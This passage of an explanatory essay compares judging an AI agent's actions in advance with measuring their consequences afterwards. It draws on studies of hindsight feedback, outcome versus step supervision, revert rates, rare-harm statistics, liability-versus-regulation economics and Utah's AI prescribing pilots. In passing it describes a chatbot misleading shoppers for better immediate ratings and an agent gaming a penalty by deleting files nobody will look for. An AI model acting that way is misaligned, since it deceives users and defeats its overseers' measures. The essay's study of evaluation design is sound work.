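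Jhang (2026) tested hindsight bias more directly in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Models estimated how likely an event was, either before or after learning what had happened, and some were told to set the outcome aside. Each estimate came from a separate conversation, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to match another. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one didn't reliably reduce hindsight bias and the other biases in the study. Jhang reports that Matsuura and colleagues (2026) had already found shifts that look like hindsight bias when models compared clinical histories.

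To match the strawberry farmer experiment most closely, researchers would show an AI judge the same steps with a good result and with a bad one, and ask each time whether the steps were acceptable. None of these studies of AI judges did that. Yan and colleagues told their judge only what had really happened, and Jhang asked how likely events were, not whether anyone had acted badly.

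## AI evaluators who measure what followed

An evaluator who measures consequences would let the shop owner's agent run its command and find out afterwards what happened to the photographer's files.

The evaluator first chooses what to measure, such as files deleted, files that nobody can restore, or money lost. Then it waits, perhaps for weeks, because the photographer may not open her account until a client asks for a picture. Somebody has to detect the loss and report it. The evaluator then has to attribute the loss to the agent and rule out other causes, such as a fault at the storage company. Finally, it has to turn the loss into a penalty, such as a lower score in training. The difficulty of each step depends greatly on the task.

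### Proofs that a computer checks

The easiest case is a mathematical proof written for a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An AI system may have found the proof through a clever idea or by trying a million variations, but that makes no difference to the check. The system's conduct was the search, and the checker examines only the proof that the search produced. It accepts or rejects the proof almost at once, so a fault doesn't stay hidden for years, and nobody has to work out what caused it.

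Choosing what to measure is the hard part, because someone must know that the formal statement is the intended one. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two). She should ask for a proof that for every number *n*, there is a prime *p* larger than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If she forgets the words "larger than *n*", the system can answer with 3 and 5, and the checker will correctly accept that proof.

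Definitions can cause the same trouble. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different. Somebody who knows the subject has to read the statement and its definitions, and check that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. That is usually much less work than reading the proof.

### Code that developers take back

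Software companies can easily measure bad code by how often developers undo it. A developer proposes a change in a *pull request*, which colleagues may review before the change goes into the codebase. If the change causes trouble, someone can submit another pull request to revert it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer had roughly doubled. The share that any human reviewed had fallen from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented from about 39% to 21%. Reverts nevertheless made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before.

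He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, whereas an evaluator who looked only at reverts would conclude that the company could safely read less of its code. Many defects and outages do not lead to a revert, and neither does code that works but is hard to maintain. A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change, and finds it easier to undo the change than to repair it. If developers read less code, they may also notice fewer problems.

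Repairs are harder to interpret. The researchers estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They had no records showing whether the extra fixes were for new AI-written faults or for old ones that developers finally had time to repair. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code, but the researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files.

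The revert rate also depends on what the evaluator divides by. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4. If a developer used to submit 100 pull requests in some period, including 5 reverts, he would now submit 180, including 7. Reverts would fall from 5% to 3.9% of his pull requests, even though their number rose. Growth in the number of changes can also lower the share by itself. If developers revert 2% of each month's changes in the following month, and the number of changes rises from 1,000 to 1,200 a month, the second month's 20 reverts are only 1.7% of its changes.

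The study also counted each revert toward the developer who submitted it, even if he was undoing a colleague's faulty change.

### Advice that goes wrong later

Bad advice can take much longer to cause harm than bad code. Suppose a chatbot advises a 40-year-old to put $100,000 of savings into a fund that charges one percentage point a year more than an equally good one. If he could have earned 5% a year in the cheaper fund, he will have about $267,000 at 65 instead of $339,000. He will probably never notice the missing $72,000, because his balance will have grown. If he does, the developer will have replaced the chatbot decades earlier, so no penalty can change how it behaves.

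Developers often ask people to rate a conversation as soon as it ends, rather than waiting to see what follows. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that such a rating is partly a forecast of how things will turn out, which the chatbot can influence. For example, a shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution will be pleased when the chatbot says that two of the sets have it, and will discover that this is false only after the television arrives.

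Their solution is *hindsight feedback*, in which the evaluator learns what the advice led to before rating it. During training, a language model played the shopper and decided what to buy, a simulation revealed whether the product met the shopper's requirement, and the model then chose the better of two conversations. The researchers trained one chatbot on 10,000 such comparisons and a second on comparisons made before the result was known.

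They then tested both chatbots on 200 people shopping for products that had to meet particular requirements. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding what, if anything, to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the highest possible score was 1. The regret rate was based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

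| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. Yet people who used the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

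Knowing the outcome helps a shopper rate a chatbot's advice, because the shopper is rating the advice's effects and not whether those effects were foreseeable. The same knowledge misleads jurors in a negligence trial, who must decide what the defendant could have foreseen.

The simulated results were forecasts, though, so this training method didn't measure actual consequences. Its advantage was that the chatbot couldn't influence the forecasts by what it told the shopper. The forecasts were also easy to make, because a list of product features was enough to determine whether a television was suitable. Hindsight feedback on the pension advice would require simulating 25 years of investment returns. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, complicated chains of events may need a more elaborate method.

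Even in the shopping test, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a shopper whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of buying a good television never learned of the harm.

### Working out which step mattered

If the evaluator knows only that a 20-step task went badly, the training method has to work out which steps to change to improve the agent. It seems that feedback on each step should have a large advantage here, and experiments on mathematics problems found one.

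Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that, under certain conditions, the data needed to learn from outcomes exceeds the data needed to learn from step scores by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. That factor may grow in proportion to the number of steps or its cube, for example, but it doesn't double with every added step.

In their model, each of *n* past attempts has *H* steps. Every step has a hidden score, and the learner sees only the total. It looks for a rule for scoring steps whose totals come closest to the ones it has seen. With high probability, when it uses this rule to predict the average total of some new way of acting, its error is at most a constant times

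*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* log(*M*/*δ*) / *n*)

*M* is the number of scoring rules the learner considers, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Quadrupling the number of attempts halves the bound.

The data coverage assumption concerns *C*, which is the largest value of a ratio calculated for each combination of situation and action. The ratio is how often the combination occurs under the new way of acting divided by how often it occurred in the data. The theorem is useful only if *C* isn't too big. If the old agent never asked for permission, *C* is infinite for a new agent that does, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

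Earlier analyses often required the data to cover whole sequences of actions, which is a much stricter requirement. Suppose the old agent chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the new one always takes the first action. At each step, the new agent takes that action only twice as often as the old one did, so *C* can be 2. But the old agent followed the new agent's full sequence in only one of every 1,048,576 attempts.

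The theorem is surprising because a learner could give step 3 too much credit and step 12 too little, and still get the totals right. Jia and colleagues show that such errors can't all cancel out if many attempts pass through the same situation. Attempts that arrive by different routes also continue in different ways, so an overestimate from one early route is combined with many later routes, and some of the totals come out wrong.

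The theorem applies only to a fixed collection of past attempts, and the rules that the learner considers must include the true one. When a language model writes one word at a time, its situation at any moment includes everything it has written so far, so two attempts that have diverged can never return to the same situation. The advantage over covering whole sequences then largely disappears.

The theorem also assumes the totals are accurate. Random errors in them may matter little, much as a court can award average damages without distorting incentives. But if nobody ever reports a certain kind of loss, more data won't reveal it. The theorem also counts only attempts, though an evaluator may have to wait years for each result.

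Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how many attempts are needed to reach a given accuracy. The number grows like *H*⁴ with outcome feedback and *H*³ with step feedback, where *H* is the number of steps in the task. A ten-step task therefore needs roughly ten times as many attempts with outcome feedback. But an evaluator who scores steps has to give ten scores for each attempt, so the total number of scores is about the same. Outcome feedback then takes less work if attempts take little effort and judging a step is as much work as checking a result.

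This depends on the total being a sum. If a lock has 20 switches that can each be up or down, and it displays how many are right, a learner can work out the combination in a modest number of attempts. If the lock only opens or stays shut, almost every attempt fails and reveals almost nothing. Ren and Xie prove that when success requires every step of an *H*-step task to be right, getting within one-eighth of the best possible success rate can take at least 2^(*H*−2) attempts, which is 262,144 for 20 steps and about 268 million for 30. An evaluator who marked each switch as right or wrong would reveal the combination almost immediately.

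Many real tasks seem to be in between. A program may fail because of one bad line, but a report with one bad paragraph can still be useful.

Learning from outcome feedback can be hard even when a task has few steps. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that collect their own data as they learn. They found that outcome feedback is nearly as good as step feedback if a single collection of data could cover everything the agent might do. But they also constructed two-step tasks in which the number of attempts needed with outcome feedback grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the score. With step feedback, it grows only with the square of the number of features.

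Jia and colleagues also prove that an evaluator who scores a step by restarting the task many times should use the change in the expected result. If a step lowers the chance of success from 60% to 20%, its score should be −40 percentage points. They show that scoring the step by the remaining 20% chance instead can teach an agent the wrong strategy.

### Learning to check steps from outcomes alone

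Outcome feedback can also train an evaluator to judge steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, a model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as right or wrong, and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. Training rewards the model only if that prediction is right. A model that checks the steps properly should usually predict better, so training should reinforce proper checking.

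The researchers trained a small model in this way on about 3,200 solutions. Its score on a test of finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. Without the written reasoning, the method improved the score by less than one point, so the reasoning seems essential.

The researchers give a lower bound on how much the model's reasoning must reveal about which steps are correct:

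*information about steps ≥ initial uncertainty − prediction error − leftover uncertainty*

Initial uncertainty is how unsure the model is about the outcome before it starts reasoning. Prediction error measures how often its final prediction is wrong. Leftover uncertainty is how unsure someone would still be about the outcome after learning which steps were right. All three are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

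Suppose the model starts with one bit of uncertainty about the answer and ends up wrong 10% of the time, which corresponds to 0.47 bits of remaining uncertainty. In mathematics, the steps nearly determine the answer, so knowing them might leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty. The reasoning must then contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

The guarantee doesn't hold if the model can predict the outcome from a shortcut, such as the style of a solution, because it then starts with little uncertainty. It also doesn't hold if training never makes the predictions accurate, or if the steps reveal little about the outcome. For example, an agent may take only sensible steps and still fail because it didn't look for a crucial document. On agent tasks, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

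The model must also be able to reason carefully to begin with. One weaker model quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to find mistakes peaked early and then declined. An evaluator who checked only its predictions would have missed the decline.

### Counting rare harms

Serious harms are often rare, which makes them slow to measure even when someone detects every case. If a system causes harm with probability *p* on each task, the chance of at least one harm in *n* independent tasks is

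*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If a harm occurs in 1 in 10,000 tasks, an evaluator has to observe about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. So an evaluator who sees no harm in 30,000 tasks can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. If only half of all harms are detected, the evaluator needs about 60,000 tasks to reach the same conclusion.

Comparing two systems takes many more. Suppose one causes harm in 1 task in 10,000 and the other in 1 in 20,000. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% chance of finding one when the systems are equally safe. If the two rates are *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of tasks each system must do is about

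*(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

This comes to about 470,000 tasks per system, in which the evaluator would expect about 47 harms from one system and 24 from the other.

The photographer's agent destroyed a stranger's data in one task per million, and the case for an approval step depended on whether it would prevent 80% or 40% of these losses. By the same formula, detecting an 80% reduction takes about 15 million tasks with the approval step and another 15 million without it, while detecting a 40% reduction takes about 78 million of each. People gave this agent ten million tasks a year, so the second comparison would take nearly eight years for each version, and the developer would have replaced the agent long before then.

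An evaluator can avoid most of this work if it knows which situations to test. Suppose the agent comes across a lost key in one task in 10,000 and misuses it 1% of the time, so that it misuses a key in one task in a million. If every test contains a lost key, about 300 tests give a 95% chance of seeing the agent misuse one. But somebody first has to realise that lost keys are dangerous, and judging conduct requires the same sort of knowledge. To turn the 1% into a rate of harm, the evaluator also has to know how often agents find lost keys in real use.

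### How a training penalty differs from damages

Suppose the evaluator has found the photographer's loss, traced it to the agent and valued it at $50,000. A court would order someone to pay her. An AI evaluator lowers the agent's score, which doesn't compensate her or restore her photographs. This doesn't matter if the deletion happened in a test with invented files, but if it happened in real use, she still needs a court or an insurer.

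The photographer gains nothing from a lower score, so she has less reason to report her loss to the evaluator than to a court.

An injurer can also take account of damages he has never had to pay, whereas a system in training learns mostly from penalties it has received. If each task carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of harm and the system trains on 10,000 tasks, there is a 37% chance that the harm never happens, in which case the system receives no penalty and a larger one would make no difference.

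The size of the penalty is also harder to set. A court can measure harm in money, the same unit as the injurer's spending on care. Suppose an agent earns one point for each finished task, and 5% of users give up when it asks for approval. Asking then loses it an average of 0.05 points per task. If asking would prevent a loss that otherwise happens once in 10,000 tasks, the penalty for that loss has to be more than 500 points (0.05 divided by 0.0001) to make asking worthwhile. If the evaluator detects only half of these losses, the penalty has to be more than 1,000 points, for the same reason that a court would double damages in that situation. To tell whether 500 points is too much or too little for the loss of a photographer's archive, someone first has to decide how many finished tasks the archive is worth.

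A system may also learn from a penalty to satisfy the measure without preventing the harm. If the evaluator counts files that owners report missing, an agent can improve its score by deleting fewer files or by deleting files that nobody will look for. Training strengthens whichever behaviour raised the score. People respond to targets in similar ways, so He and colleagues checked whether developers had doubled their output by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. They found no sign of this, because the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. The check required them to examine what the developers had done as well as the total.

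## Choosing what an AI evaluator should judge

Someone designing an evaluation has to decide whether to have a reviewer judge each action, to measure what happens afterwards, or to do both. Lawmakers have a similar choice between safety regulation, which tells people what to do before anyone gets hurt, and liability, which makes them pay afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that affect which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the people responsible could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each control costs to run.

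An AI evaluator can often step in before any harm occurs, so regulation is a closer comparison than negligence.

### Four questions

A designer can treat the four factors as questions and ask them in order. An early answer can rule out one of the checks before anyone has to estimate its cost.

| Question | Shavell's factor | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo the harm? | Inability to pay | Judge the action before it happens |
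| Will someone see the harm and trace it to the system? | Escape from suit | Judge the action |
| Does the evaluator know good conduct when shown it? | Relative knowledge | Measure the results |
| Is the check worth what it costs? | Administrative cost | Use a cheaper check or none |

An AI agent can't compensate anyone, so the question is whether the harm it causes can be repaired. A shop can correct a wrong price on its website in a minute, but it can't recall a confidential file that strangers have copied. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* similarly concludes that when accidents cause harm that money can't fully compensate, such as death or serious injury, negligence liability alone works badly and it may be best to add safety regulation. Designers can sometimes make harm reversible, for instance by keeping deleted files for thirty days.

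The answer to the second question depends on who would notice the harm. Shavell gives the example of people exposed to a carcinogen they can't see or smell, who have no reason to complain. An agent that breaks a company's login page will draw complaints within minutes, whereas a chatbot that recommends an expensive pension fund may never draw one. Even visible harm can be so rare that it takes years to measure, as with the agent that deleted the photographer's files.

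Answering the third question requires less of the evaluator than doing the task would. A manager may know that an agent should make a backup before deleting records, without being able to write either command. Shavell (1983) observes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that almost everyone knows it is too dangerous to drive fast past a school or take explosives through a tunnel. But a regulator knows very little about whether a particular tree in someone's garden will fall on the neighbour's garage. Cooter's rule likewise recommends standards when officials know what people ought to do.

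A designer can test the evaluator by showing it a mix of good and bad past actions, with the results hidden to avoid hindsight bias. The test also gives rough estimates of how much harm a review would stop and how many good actions it would block. If the evaluator does badly, and the harm is irreversible or hard to see, neither judging actions nor judging outcomes is good enough. The designer should then restrict what the system can do, for example by not letting it delete anything.

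Shavell says liability generally has a cost advantage because courts have work to do only when harm occurs. This advantage is smaller for an AI evaluator. Courts wait for victims to come forward, but a company may have to monitor every change to its database to find the harmful ones. Conduct can also be easy to judge. An inspector can see whether a factory's smokestack is tall enough, and a program can check whether a backup exists.

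### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent makes changes to a company's database, and 1% of them are harmful. Each harmful change costs *h*. The company can have someone review every change in advance, which costs 15 per change and stops 70% of the harm. The reviewer also wrongly blocks 5% of the good changes, at a cost of 40 each. Alternatively, the company can measure the effects and correct the agent when something goes wrong, which costs 2 per change and prevents 40% of later harm.

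As in Shavell's accident model, the aim is to minimise the total cost of precautions and expected harm. With no check, the expected cost per change is 0.01*h*. Wrongly blocked changes add 0.99 × 0.05 × 40, or 1.98, to the cost of review. The costs of the two checks are therefore

*review: 15 + 1.98 + 0.3 × 0.01h = 16.98 + 0.003h*

*measurement: 2 + 0.6 × 0.01h = 2 + 0.006h*

Measurement is better than no check if 2 + 0.006*h* is less than 0.01*h*, which means that *h* must be above 500. Review is better than measurement if

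*16.98 + 0.003h < 2 + 0.006h*

*14.98 < 0.003h*

so *h* must be above about 5,000 (4,993, to be exact).

| Cost of a harmful change | No check | Measurement | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 17.9 |
| 2,000 | 20.0 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 47.0 |

It is tempting to conclude that the company should always review changes if enough is at stake. But that depends on how good the reviewer is. If review stops a share *r* of the harm, it beats measurement only if

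*14.98 < 0.01(r − 0.4)h*

If *r* is 50%, *h* must be above 14,980. However large *h* is, the right-hand side is zero if *r* is 40% and negative if *r* is lower. A reviewer who stops 40% of the harm or less therefore never beats measurement, because measurement prevents at least as much harm and costs less.

This result may not hold when harm is irreversible, because measurement prevents only *later* harm. The company has to let something go wrong before it can correct the agent. Over 100,000 changes, the first loss hardly matters. But if the first harmful change destroys the only copy of the company's customer records and puts it out of business, there is no later harm to prevent, and the choice is between review and no check. A reviewer who stops only 40% of the harm is then worth having if 16.98 + 0.006*h* is less than 0.01*h*, or when *h* is above 4,245.

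Many irreversible harms aren't this extreme. If an agent destroys one photographer's archive, measuring the loss may protect the next photographer but does nothing for the first. The formula adds up everyone's losses, so an evaluation that sacrifices the first archive to save later ones counts as worthwhile, though the first photographer might reasonably object.

### Using both checks

The company doesn't have to choose only one check. Suppose measurement also prevents 40% of the harm that gets past the reviewer. The cost of using both is then

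*18.98 + 0.0018h*

This is less than the cost of measurement alone when *h* is above about 4,040, and of review alone when *h* is above about 1,670. Review alone is therefore never the cheapest option in this example. Harm that a reviewer misses may be harder to detect later, so measurement could prevent less than 40% of it. But if *h* is 5,000, review leaves an expected harm of 15 per change, and spending 2 on measurement is worthwhile if it prevents more than about 13% of that harm.

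The weak reviewer also looks better as an addition to measurement than as a replacement for it. A reviewer who stops only 40% of the harm is worth adding when *h* is above 7,075.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell works out how best to combine liability and regulation. In his numerical example, injurers would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident. Each injurer knows how much harm he would cause, but the regulator knows only the distribution, so it has to set one standard of care for everyone. Without liability, the best standard is to spend $86.12 on care, which is right for someone who would cause $55,000 of harm but too much or too little for nearly everyone else.

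Liability lets injurers adjust their care to the risk they pose, but it gives them too little incentive to be careful if they might escape a lawsuit or can't pay full damages.

| Injurer's assets | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better control if used alone | Best safety standard with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

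In the first two rows, the best policy uses both controls and lowers the safety standard. In the first row, the $70 standard affects only injurers who would cause less than about $13,000 of harm. The others already spend more than that on safety because they might have to pay damages. In the last row, liability is too weak to make anyone spend more than the standard, so it adds nothing.

This suggests that a company that measures results well can use a more lenient review. Its reviewer might block only clearly unacceptable changes, such as deleting backups, and leave finer judgements until the results are in. But Shavell's injurers know how much harm they could do, and an agent may not. In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the risk that injurers don't. If injurers underestimate the harm by $10,000, the best standard in the first row rises from $70 to $81. If they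 overestimate it by $10,000, the regulator should set no standard. An evaluator who knows about a danger the agent has missed therefore has a reason to be stricter.

The company can also save money by reviewing only the changes that need it. Suppose it can sort the agent's changes by type into two equal groups, each with the same number of harmful changes. A harmful change would cost 1,000 in one group and 9,000 in the other. Measuring and reviewing every change costs about 28 per change. Measuring every change but reviewing only those in the more dangerous group costs about 21.6, so the company could spend up to 6.4 per change on telling the two groups apart.

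Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give another reason for using both regulation and liability. They find that when people are uncertain what a negligence court will demand, they can take the wrong amount of care, and that safety regulation can correct some of these errors. They note in their 1987 working paper that governments often combine the two. American drug companies, for example, must test a new drug before selling it, and patients can still sue them afterwards.

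Suppose a developer thinks a court is equally likely to demand any whole number of hours of testing from one to ten. If it tests for six hours, it has a 40% chance of falling short. A seventh hour would reduce that to 30%. Suppose a regulator then requires at least three hours, and the developer concludes that no court will demand less. Eight possibilities remain, so six hours leaves a 50% chance of falling short and seven hours leaves 37.5%. The seventh hour now reduces the chance by 12.5 percentage points instead of 10, which gives the developer more reason to do it, even though the regulator requires just three.

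This is why Kolstad and colleagues recommend setting the minimum below the optimal level of care when courts also apply negligence. Their result depends on the assumption that a minimum rules out the lowest standards and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. They also warn that a minimum makes matters worse if people are already too careful. For example, an AI agent that already asks for permission before every small change probably doesn't need another rule requiring it to.

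### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah shows how an evaluation can change as a system gains a record. In October 2026, the state began letting an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot has three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
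- In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions every day.
- In the third stage, a doctor reviews a sample of its prescriptions every week.

In the later stages, the doctor is still judging conduct rather than measuring harm. He reads a prescription and decides whether it was appropriate. Acne treatments usually take weeks to work, so a doctor who reviews yesterday's prescriptions can't know whether they helped. He might approve of a cream that later gives the patient a rash, or disapprove of one that clears up her skin.

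Moving the review to the next day is reasonable if the harm is reversible. A patient who has used the wrong cream once can usually stop. The pilot makes serious harm less likely by excluding oral medication and severe acne and by limiting the system to treatments approved in advance. The weekly samples offer less protection to individual patients, because a doctor who reads only a small share of the prescriptions never sees most of the mistakes. They can still show how often the system makes mistakes that a doctor would recognise.

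ASCO AI in Oncology reports the company's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. This figure also measures conduct. Some of the other recommendations may have been equally good treatments, and the clinicians may have shared some of the system's mistakes.

In an earlier Utah pilot with a similar design, run by Doctronic, an AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that a doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which doctors check a random sample of about 10%. National Law Review adds that the company must also report patient satisfaction and how long renewals take. Satisfaction is a consequence of the renewal, but a patient can be satisfied with a quick renewal of a drug she should have stopped taking.

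That pilot has already caused a dispute over whether review after the fact is enough. *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, an article by the law firm Hooper Lundy, reports that in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the pilot. The article also reports that a comparison of the AI's decisions with those of supervising clinicians had found only incidents of "minor-to-moderate risk" or less. If the AI and the clinician both renewed a drug that later harmed someone, this comparison would not reveal the harm.

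To measure harm in the acne pilot, the company could ask every patient after eight weeks whether her skin had improved and the treatment had caused irritation. Patients can see both, but some acne improves or gets worse without treatment, so a comparison group would help. A hundred patients would be too few to reveal rare reactions. Still, follow-up messages are cheap and most of the harm is probably easy to notice, so adding measurement to the doctors' reviews seems worthwhile here. The state's agreement requires the company to monitor risks, which could include sending these messages, but the only checks described in the three stages are doctors' reviews.

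Liability provides another check on consequences. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the Utah office's agreement with the company, largely preserves physically harmed patients' right to sue and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the system's outputs. The pilot therefore combines advance rules with liability, as Shavell and Kolstad and colleagues recommend for some risks. But few people will sue over a rash that goes away in a week, so courts are unlikely to hear about most mild harm.
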